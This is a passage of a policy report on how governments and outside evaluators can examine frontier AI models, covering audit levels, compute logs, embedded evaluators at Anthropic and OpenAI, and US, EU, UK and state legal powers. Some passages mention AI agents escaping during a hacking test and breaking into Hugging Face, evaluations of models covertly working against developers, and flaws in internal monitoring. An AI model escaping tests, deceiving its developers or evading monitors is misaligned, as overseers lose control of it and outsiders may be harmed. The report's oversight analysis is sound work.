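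Officials with access to a company's internal records would also have to decide how far to believe them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits by how much confidence they justify, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 is the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, uses more non-public information and examines the whole company. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and the paper says that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. So for some years, officials would be taking part of the records on trust.

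### Compute logs

Compute logs are one way to check a company's account of its work, because any large project needs chips. Brundage and colleagues list compute allocation among the things auditors should be able to examine.

Take a company with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which uses 40% of that capacity for 30 days. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is:

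100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

That is enough for a very large training run and just above the threshold at which some reporting duties begin. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time could train on about 170 trillion tokens.

But running a finished model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token. With the same 1.04 × 10^26 operations, the company could have processed about 520 trillion tokens for customers and trained nothing, run 1,000 experiments that each used 100 chips for the whole month, or had AI agents doing its own research around the clock. An inspector who has only the total cannot tell which one took place.

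Individual log entries help narrow down what the chips are being used for. A job that holds most of the chips for a month and regularly saves new copies of a model's weights is probably training. A workload that rises in the morning and falls at night is probably serving customers. An inspector could also check whether a company that announced a pause in training had stopped, or see that a growing share of a company's chips was going to AI agents.

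Some work would remain ambiguous even then. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task a huge number of times, and the company adjusts the model's weights according to which attempts succeeded. Making the attempts uses the chips in much the same way as answering customers does. A company can also use a finished model to write training examples for the next one. This looks like ordinary use on the chips, and it is part of training only because of how the company later uses the text.

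An inspector would need to know which model each computing job loaded, who started it and where the output went. The developer records most of this information itself, so the inspector would have to check it against other evidence, such as staff interviews, power use or a cloud provider's records. The developer would lose a lot of privacy, because anyone who saw the full log could work out when its next model was likely to arrive and which research it was prioritizing.

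### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works in a developer's office with a staff login can investigate a question by checking a log, reading a related document and talking to the engineer who wrote it. Since autumn 2026, the companies have expanded access most at this level, but only for private organisations.

The first issue to settle was who would control publication. Anthropic's Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have editorial independence. But as late as 5 October, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets reaching rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees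 watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on the risks of misaligned models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch.

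Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what the company removed. This is a good compromise because readers at least learn that a dispute exists.

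Because METR is not allowed to see the architecture, it may know less about how the model is built than a white-box tester would, but it knows far more about how the company uses the model. Knowing how the company uses it is probably more useful for answering questions about AI-accelerated research.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

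The choice of Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as another evaluator raised a separate concern about financial independence. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models.

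#### OpenAI

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what staff tell them |
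| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Depending on the task, the assessors may get access to versions of models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. This access is deeper than any that either government is publicly known to have had.

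But this access is well short of what an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale as saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If someone who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, they have to tell the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

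Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say that it refused. These limits keep rumours out of the reports, but they make it harder to report a problem that only a few frightened employees know about.

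In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason, staff who heard about the dismissals may be more reluctant to talk to an assessor.

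OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. thezvi thought the projects were worthwhile and the partners credible, but that the terms did not meet Altman's promise. That seems fair, since even limited access has produced results. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

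Shortages of time and staff limit evaluators as much as restricted permissions do. Mother Jones reported that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days in total at OpenAI, and had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. A government team with the right to see every log would face the same problem unless it had enough skilled people to read them.

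Governments do not automatically learn what embedded evaluators find. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish shortened reports and give the full versions to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. The terms reported at Anthropic and OpenAI do not provide for sharing full reports with a government, so an official in Washington or London who wants to know what was redacted would have to ask the company that requested the redaction.

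## What law governments can rely on

If Anthropic refused to give American testers access to its next model, the Commerce Department probably could not enforce its agreement with the company, which is a memorandum of understanding. Officials would have to rely on a law instead. The United States has several that might help, though Congress wrote none of them for AI testing. The European Union has a suitable law, but it mainly covers models on the EU market, and Britain has very little law to rely on.

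### What a memorandum binds anyone to do

To decide whether a document is a contract, whatever its title, an American court would look for reasonably definite terms, something of value promised on each side, and signs that both parties meant to be bound. A document titled "memorandum of understanding" can meet all of these tests. It can also combine a binding promise of secrecy with a nonbinding statement of intent about access. If one party is the federal government, the official who signed for it must also have had authority to bind it.

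Outsiders can't apply these tests to the American memoranda without seeing the text. The form is still some evidence that they aren't binding, since well-advised parties who wanted an enforceable promise of access would have had little reason to choose a memorandum. English courts presume that businesses intend their agreements to be binding unless the agreement plainly says otherwise, as the three published British memoranda do.

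Suppose a contract required a developer to give testers a version of its model with the safeguards off 20 working days before release, and the developer launched without doing so. The government could sue, but the usual remedy for breach of contract is money to cover the loss, and the loss from a missed test is hard to value. A judge could order the company to provide the model, but judges have discretion over such orders, and customers might have been using the model for weeks by the time one was issued.

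The parties could strengthen a contract by agreeing on a reasonable sum for each day of missed access, naming the judge or arbitrator who hears urgent disputes, and requiring several months' notice before either side leaves. The notice period may matter most, because a company that can leave on the day of a dispute has promised very little. A contract would also bind the government, for example to delete what it received. But no company has to sign one, so a contract only helps against developers that agreed while relations were good.

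Whatever form an agreement takes, 18 U.S.C. 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly lie to federal officials about something material to their work, even in a voluntary conversation. A developer may decline to tell CAISI about an internal model, but it risks prosecution if it claims the model doesn't exist.

### Cooperative research agreements

NIST already has a power that could turn a testing arrangement into a contract. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, part of a 1980s law on moving technology out of government laboratories, a federal laboratory may sign a cooperative research and development agreement with a company. Both can contribute staff, equipment, facilities or intellectual property. The company can also contribute money, but the government cannot pay the company. Joint testing fits this description well, since NIST would provide testers and the developer would provide its model.

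The statute also covers matters that a memorandum often leaves vague, such as who owns an invention that comes out of the work. It protects confidential business information, which is one reason a developer might prefer this form of agreement. The head of the department may reserve 30 days to disapprove an agreement or require changes, so officials should not count on signing one during an emergency.

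NIST has used its power to sign cooperative research agreements for AI before. In November 2023 it invited organisations to join an AI safety consortium and told them they would generally have to sign such an agreement. NIST is not publicly known to have used this power for its testing agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service describes the earlier testing agreements without naming a legal authority for them. The phrase "collaborative research" in an announcement is weak evidence either way, because NIST's founding statute separately allows it to enter into contracts and research arrangements.

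Even a cooperative research agreement would not give NIST the power to compel access, because it is voluntary and such agreements commonly let either side leave after written notice. Until one side leaves, however, its duties are easier to enforce than those in a memorandum.

The testing center may have less legal protection than the agreements do. Congress gave NIST a general role in AI measurement and standards in 2020, but no statute names the center or requires the Commerce Department to keep it. The commerce secretary was therefore able to rename it and change its priorities in June 2025 without asking Congress. If another secretary closed it, a contract signed by NIST would probably remain in force, since the government would still be a party, but there might be nobody left to do the testing.

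### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the American law that people most often suggest using to compel a developer. Congress passed it in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Later presidents have used it for purposes as different as missile production and baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Three of its powers are relevant to AI, and they serve very different purposes.

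#### The power to gather information

Section 705 of the Act allows the president to obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or other means. He can require reports, make companies keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect books, records, premises and property. This is the closest American law comes to a general right to inspect a frontier developer.

Compute logs and documentation of internal deployment would fit this power fairly easily because they are records. Testing a model is harder to fit. A government lawyer could argue that the weights are property and that running the model is a way of inspecting them. The company could reply that inspecting a factory doesn't include operating its machines for three weeks with the owner's electricity and engineers. The company's argument seems stronger the more work officials ask its staff to do, such as building a version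 of the model without safeguards.

The information must also help officials administer or enforce the Act. Administering it includes studying whether American industry can support the national defence, so a demand for information about a model's hacking ability would be easier to justify than one about its effect on consumers. Before demanding information, officials must define the scope and purpose of their inquiry and establish that no other agency has adequate data.

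A person who wilfully refuses a government demand faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be too small to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the threat of prison would matter to the executive who had to sign the refusal. Officials can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena, and a company that defies the court is in contempt. If the company contests the demand, the case could take weeks or months.

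#### Shelter for voluntary agreements

Section 708 gives companies that cooperate with each other under a government-approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims. It also gives them a defence against breach of contract claims if emergency action under the agreement was the main cause of the breach. It does not give the president power to force a company to do anything.

Trump used this section in June 2026 to let munitions makers work together on shortages. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reported that the arrangement had been nine months in the making. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible, wanted the companies' "collective wisdom" on supply problems.

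Frontier developers could use the same antitrust protection. Crowell & Moring warned that the developers' regular meetings under the September Accord might raise antitrust concerns, and the risk would be greater if several rivals agreed to hold back similar models after a discovery. An agreement under section 708 could let them share the discovery and coordinate a response with officials present. But if the agreement took nine months to prepare, it would have to be in place before the emergency. It also would not bind a developer that didn't join.

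#### Priority orders

Title I of the Defense Production Act allows the president to make a company accept a government order and fill it ahead of others. The Commerce Department calls this a rated order. A shipyard that receives one, for example, can pass the rating on to its steel supplier, which then has to serve the shipyard before its ordinary customers.

The Act covers services as well as goods, so officials might order time on a model or on the chips that run it. This seems plausible for a model already on sale. If the NSA needed a great deal of capacity on a commercial model to look for flaws in the power grid's software, a rated order could put the agency ahead of other customers.

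A priority order would work much less well for an unreleased model. A supplier may ordinarily reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or that it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. An internal model fits the second exception almost perfectly. The Commerce Department can require the developer to accept the order anyway, but the developer would then argue that the government was using a law about which deliveries come first to create a new product.

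A supplier normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order, depending on the order's priority, but only hours for some emergency orders. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) also lists two findings for the president to make: that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, and that the need cannot be met without significant disruption to the civilian market. The statute requires these findings for controls on a material's general distribution in that market, so a single order for testing time might not need them.

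Congress may soon narrow Title I. H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. If a developer's test produced an alarming result, the president would have to declare an emergency before issuing an order, even though the public might never have heard of the model.

#### When the Act expires

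Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, and its expiry date, which has moved several times, is now 11 December 2026. The Act lapsed in October 2025. Congress revived it in November and extended it to 30 January 2026, then to 30 September, according to the February update of the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress set the current date in section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding bill. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

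Some of the powers would remain after that date. Section 708, which protects voluntary agreements, and section 707, which protects companies from liability for obeying an order under the Act, are permanent. Title I and section 705 are not on the Congressional Research Service's list of permanent provisions. If the Act lapsed, the government could still protect developers that cooperated but would have a much weaker claim to compel those that didn't.

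It is unclear whether the president's power to gather information under section 705 outlasts the Act. The section grants that power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but the clause that ends the Act doesn't exempt section 705. Officials could rely on the first provision and a company on the second, and a judge would have to decide. The position on priority orders is clearer. During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone advised in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies could not issue new rated contracts, though they could arguably still place rated orders under existing ones.

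Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times, so another extension seems likely. It could come in the annual defence bill or in another stopgap funding bill. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists a stopgap lasting into January or March 2027 as one possible outcome for government funding. An extension under H.R. 7688 would last until September 2031, but the bill had no Senate companion in August. Drafters of an access agreement should not make its emergency terms depend wholly on a law that Congress keeps renewing for a few months at a time.

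### The training-run reports that Biden required

The federal government has already used the Defense Production Act on AI developers once. In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. They had to report on:

- their training activities, planned or under way, and how they protected these from theft and sabotage
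- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests.

Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The hypothetical company with 100,000 chips running at 40% of capacity would cross the first threshold in about 29 days. Companies also had to report large computing clusters, including their locations and computing power.

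In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report relevant training runs and computing clusters each quarter, including any planned for the next six months. Companies would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions and seven days to clarify their answers. The department never finished the rule. On 20 January 2025 President Trump rescinded the underlying order, Executive Order 14110, through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

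The reporting duty gave officials no right to test anything, but a government that learns of a training run while it is under way can ask about the model months before launch. Under the proposed rule, officials would normally have heard of a run before it began, but they could have heard of it only afterward if the company planned and started it between two reports.

Trump's rescission ended the duty but did not change the statute behind it. A president could impose a similar duty again while section 705 is in force, though a company might challenge it as stretching a law about industrial capacity. Nothing in Trump's June 2026 order clearly prevents this. Section 3(c) bars officials from treating section 3 of the order as authority for compulsory licensing, and section 5(a) preserves the powers that other laws give to agencies.

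### Other American powers

Some general powers might sometimes work faster than the Defense Production Act. If prosecutors have good reason to think a crime has occurred, a judge can issue a search warrant the same day. In section 4 of the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecutions of anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers, so an incident like the Hugging Face break-in could interest the Justice Department. But the main hacking statute generally requires intent or knowledge, and a company whose agents escaped during a test would say nobody there meant them to attack anyone. Investigators executing a warrant also look for evidence of a crime rather than assess everything a model can do.

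The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order companies to file special reports about their business even when it doesn't suspect an offence. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about the safety of chatbots that act as companions. The commission could use such an order to ask how a company tests its models, if it had an interest within its remit. It would receive written answers and documents weeks later.

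Export controls are quicker and tougher, as Anthropic found in June 2026, when a Commerce Department directive forced it to withdraw its best models from the world market. They allow the government to stop a company from sharing a model with foreigners, but they don't entitle officials to test it. A company facing such a ban might offer officials almost anything to get it lifted, but it would be granting access out of fear, not because they have a legal right to inspect. Access obtained this way also leaves largely unsettled what officials may do with the model once they have it.

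The government can also bargain as a customer. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that buys a model can write testing rights into the purchase contract, and a court will enforce them like any other commercial term. This works best with companies that want government business, and it covers only what they sell, so an internal research model would fall outside the contract unless the buyer had included it.

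### The European Union's power to demand access

The European Union has the clearest compulsory power to examine a general-purpose AI model. Its AI Act gives this power to the European Commission, which acts through the AI Office. Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The process can run through four steps:

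1. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which it asks the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission may demand the technical documentation that developers must keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request has to include its legal basis and purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.
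3. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the information is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk across the Union. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts and may require access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
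4. Under Article 93, the Commission may require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It may also restrict the model, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it.

The Commission would normally begin with a request for information, because it can demand access to the model only on one of the two grounds in the third step. A formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can allow the Commission to use the second ground.

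This goes further than anything the American or British testers have in writing. An API would allow ordinary queries, and "further appropriate technical means" could cover access to a model without safeguards, fine-tuning or even the model's activations. The Act doesn't mention weights, which are distinct from source code, but its broad wording gives the Commission a reasonable argument for examining both. A developer would probably reply that tests on its own machines were enough.

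A company that refuses access, ignores a request or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. That is enough to influence a board's decision, unlike the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine.

The powers apply whether or not a company has joined a voluntary scheme. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the Commission can still demand information about a Meta model on the European market. A developer based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a model there.

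The Commission's power to examine models is weaker for those that have caused the most alarm in 2026. The AI Act mainly concerns models that a developer places on the European market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. The exclusion is not complete, because a developer of a model with systemic risks has to assess and reduce those risks over the model's whole life, and documents from its development may become relevant later. But a company that kept a model in its American offices, used it only for its own research and never offered it in Europe would have a good argument that the Commission had no right to examine it. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

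Speed is another weakness. The Act sets no general deadline for answering a request, so the Commission chooses one each time. It could choose a short one, but it has to consult the board before an evaluation, give reasons, and expect a legal challenge if it moves carelessly. These protections for the company are sensible, but they make the process better suited to a careful investigation over weeks or months than to the first two days after an escape.

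A developer might also face contradictory orders. In June the American government barred non-US nationals from using two Anthropic models. If the AI Office had been able to demand those models at the time for its European staff to test, Anthropic could have been forced to either break American export law or risk a European fine. A legal power to demand access is therefore weaker when the model, its makers and most of the chips are in another country whose government objects.

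### What Britain can do without a bill

No AI statute lets the British government make a developer provide a model for testing. UK AISI is part of the government's technology department and has no founding act or investigative powers of its own. Ministers can ask regulators to use their investigative powers, but Parliament designed those powers for different problems.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, probably has the powers closest to a right to test. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can demand information from search services and services on which users share content, and it can require a company to let it remotely watch the company's systems or a test of them. Some chatbots fall within the Act, particularly those that search the web. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Ofcom may use these powers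 only for its online safety duties, so they would suit an inquiry into illegal images much better than one into whether an unreleased model can attack a bank.

The Information Commissioner can demand information from organisations that handle personal data and can inspect how they do it. These powers cover some AI developers, because their training data often includes people's names and writings, but they don't give the commissioner a general power to test for dangerous capabilities. Under a 2024 law on digital markets, the competition authority can require a large technology company to run a demonstration or test, but only for questions about competition. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can demand information when someone buys control of a sensitive company or asset, including one in AI, but not when a developer only releases a new model.

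The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make temporary emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security in Britain. The regulations can provide for requisitioning property, so in principle they could require a company to hand over a copy of a model. They must be necessary and urgently needed, and existing law must be inadequate. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

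This is the fastest British option but the least proven. Ministers did not use it even during the Covid pandemic, relying on other laws instead. It would also be of little use if the weights were on a server in California and nobody in Britain could retrieve them. The two parliamentary committees that asked for new statutory powers were right that existing law has a gap, and combining several regulators' powers would not fill it.

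### State reports and unfinished federal bills

California and New York have passed laws specifically about frontier developers. Both laws give officials more information than they had before, but not the right to test a model before release.

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety framework and send the state summaries of internal risk every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule if they notify the state in writing. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

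Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceptive behaviour by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a hacking test, and the published accounts describe no injuries, so OpenAI could have argued that this law did not require it to report the break-in.

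SB 53 lets a company remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from the documents it publishes, but the company must explain why and keep the full versions for five years. This could help an investigator with a subpoena, who would know that the missing material existed. The attorney general has general powers to investigate violations of state law, so California could obtain records in a dispute even though the act doesn't provide for routine inspections.

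New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The state is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. This office may be more useful than the 72-hour deadline, because an incident report only helps if the recipient knows what to ask next. It is not yet clear how much the office can demand beyond the required reports.

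The Trump administration objects to separate state AI laws, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, though, so companies have to comply unless a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it.

A few bills in Congress would go further than reporting. The Congressional Research Service names the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, as one that would require evaluation before deployment. That bill mainly concerns discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, and the developer or an outside auditor would do the evaluation, not government testers inside the company. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would set out frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier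 models, but it has no legal force and can change completely before anyone introduces it.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes much closer to compulsory access. It would have the Energy Department run an evaluation programme for advanced AI, which developers would have to join before deploying a system. The department could ask for code, training data and weights, and a developer that deployed without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. This would give the government far more access than any current agreement is known to provide. The government might not be able to use it all at first, since it would need secure machines and enough skilled people to examine the material.

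None of these measures had become law by early December 2026. Any bill still unfinished when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers by wide margins, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). That probably makes a hearing on compulsory testing more likely, because some of its strongest supporters are Democrats. A bill would still need enough Republican votes to pass the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

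### Who can compel what

The table lists the powers most relevant to a developer that refuses to cooperate. The developer can challenge most demands made under these powers in court, so the times apply when it complies or a judge acts quickly.

| Who | What they can compel | From whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI or the NSA, under the current voluntary arrangements | No access is publicly known to be enforceable | Nobody | At whatever speed the company accepts |
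| US president, section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Reports, records, testimony and inspections; model testing is uncertain | Any person within American jurisdiction | By the deadline in the demand; the power is in doubt after 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it |
| US president, Title I of the same act | Priority for government orders, probably including some AI services | Suppliers; weak for models never sold | A reply in 10 or 15 working days, or hours in some emergencies; no new rated contracts after 11 December without renewal |
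| US prosecutors with a search warrant | Evidence of a suspected crime | Whoever holds it | Possibly the same day |
| Federal Trade Commission | Special reports and documents within its remit | Most companies | Usually weeks |
| European Commission | Information, model access and source code | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | By a deadline the Commission sets; probably weeks or months for an evaluation |
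| UK AISI | Nothing | Nobody | At whatever speed the company accepts |
| British ministers, Civil Contingencies Act | Potentially property, including a copy of a model | People and companies Britain can reach | Within days, but only in a serious emergency |
| California | Risk summaries and incident reports, with no routine model access | Large frontier developers for summaries; frontier developers for incidents | Quarterly or on another reasonable schedule; 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
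| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Incident reports, with no general right to test models | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |

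## Protecting trade secrets and model weights

A developer that lets officials examine a model, willingly or under a legal order, has to show them information that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal. The weights would be the worst loss, because a thief who copies them has the finished product and can train away its refusals. They are also easy to carry, since a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

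Training methods can be smaller still, since a researcher who learns which mix of data solved a problem for a rival can remember it without a file. Safeguard designs are worth more to attackers than to competitors, since someone who knows how a filter scores messages can write a message that scores low. Release plans lose their value on launch day, but until then a competitor could rush to release its own model, or an investor could trade on the date.

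American secrecy law deals mostly with officials who disclose what a company told them. It gives some protection to release plans and training methods, but almost no protection against a foreign intelligence service copying the weights.

### The criminal ban on disclosure

Under the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905), a federal employee who unlawfully reveals a company's trade secrets, processes or "style of work" faces a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from the job. NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information* reprints the text, which covers anything the employee learned through official duties, so the Act would cover most of what a tester sees.

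The ban has several gaps. It applies only to disclosures "not authorized by law", so Congress can lift it with another statute. It doesn't stop an agency from using a secret internally. It covers private-sector staff on loan to an agency if the person "is or was" assigned there, but it describes officials only as "being an officer or employee". A government tester who disclosed a secret after resigning could therefore argue that the ban no longer applied. The text doesn't mention ordinary contractors.

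Enforcement depends on prosecutors, because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a company cannot sue under this section. A company can still ask a court to block an agency's planned release as unlawful. TRAC Reports' *Disclosure of confidential information generally* had counted two prosecutions under the section in fiscal year 2026 by August. Such leaks may be rare, but so few prosecutions would not frighten a tester who was considering one. A tester who took secrets to a rival would probably worry more about an ordinary trade secret lawsuit, which the developer could bring against both him and his new employer.

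### Public-records requests after Argus Leader

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from someone else. From 1974, courts generally protected such information only if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain information in the future or would cause the company substantial competitive harm.

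The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the government how much each store received in food-stamp payments every year. A trial judge found the claims of competitive harm speculative and ordered the government to release the figures. The justices reversed the ruling six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. They held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy.

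Agencies now work through three questions from the Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information*:

1. Does the company normally keep the information private? If not, the exemption doesn't apply.
2. Did the government promise secrecy, expressly or by implication? If so, the information is confidential.
3. If it made no promise, did it indicate that it would publish the information? If it did not, the information is still confidential.

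The Supreme Court left open whether a company needs a government assurance of confidentiality, but multiple courts have since held that it does not, according to the law-firm page *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*. A developer's information can therefore be exempt from disclosure even if the government has said nothing about keeping it confidential.

The 2019 ruling had a limited effect on companies that volunteer information. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* recounts that the federal appeals court in Washington had protected voluntary submissions since 1992, provided the company didn't customarily publish the information. The ruling would matter more if Congress made testing compulsory, because information that companies had to hand over would get the same protection as information they volunteered.

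The exemption covers information "obtained from a person", so it may not protect AI test results that government staff produced themselves, except where those results reveal something the company supplied. If it doesn't apply, officials would have to rely on another exemption, such as the ones for classified material and internal deliberations. None of the exemptions allows an agency to withhold records from Congress.

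### Secrecy under a cooperative research agreement

The cooperative research agreements that NIST has authority to sign fill part of this gap. One of the two secrecy rules that the U.S. Congress set for them bars an agency from disclosing trade secrets or confidential business information that it obtained from its partner during the work. This ban has no time limit and leaves officials no discretion, so it also appears to satisfy Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute requires an agency to withhold.

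The second rule covers the results of the joint research. The laboratory director "may" protect a result for up to five years if it would have counted as a trade secret had the company produced it. Five years is a long time for a frontier model, which its developer may replace within months, but a new technique for finding faults in models could stay valuable for longer. Since 2021, an agency has been able to extend the protection to a total of 30 years if the nature of the information, "including nuclear technology", means it could take that long to reach the market. AI developers would find it hard to meet that condition because they bring products to market so quickly.

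The first rule may not keep a developer's secrets out of lawsuits. According to the legal research service Midpage, the two sides in *Hitkansut LLC v. United States* disputed whether the rule blocks disclosure to an opponent in court or only exempts records from public requests.

### How a promise of secrecy can create a property right

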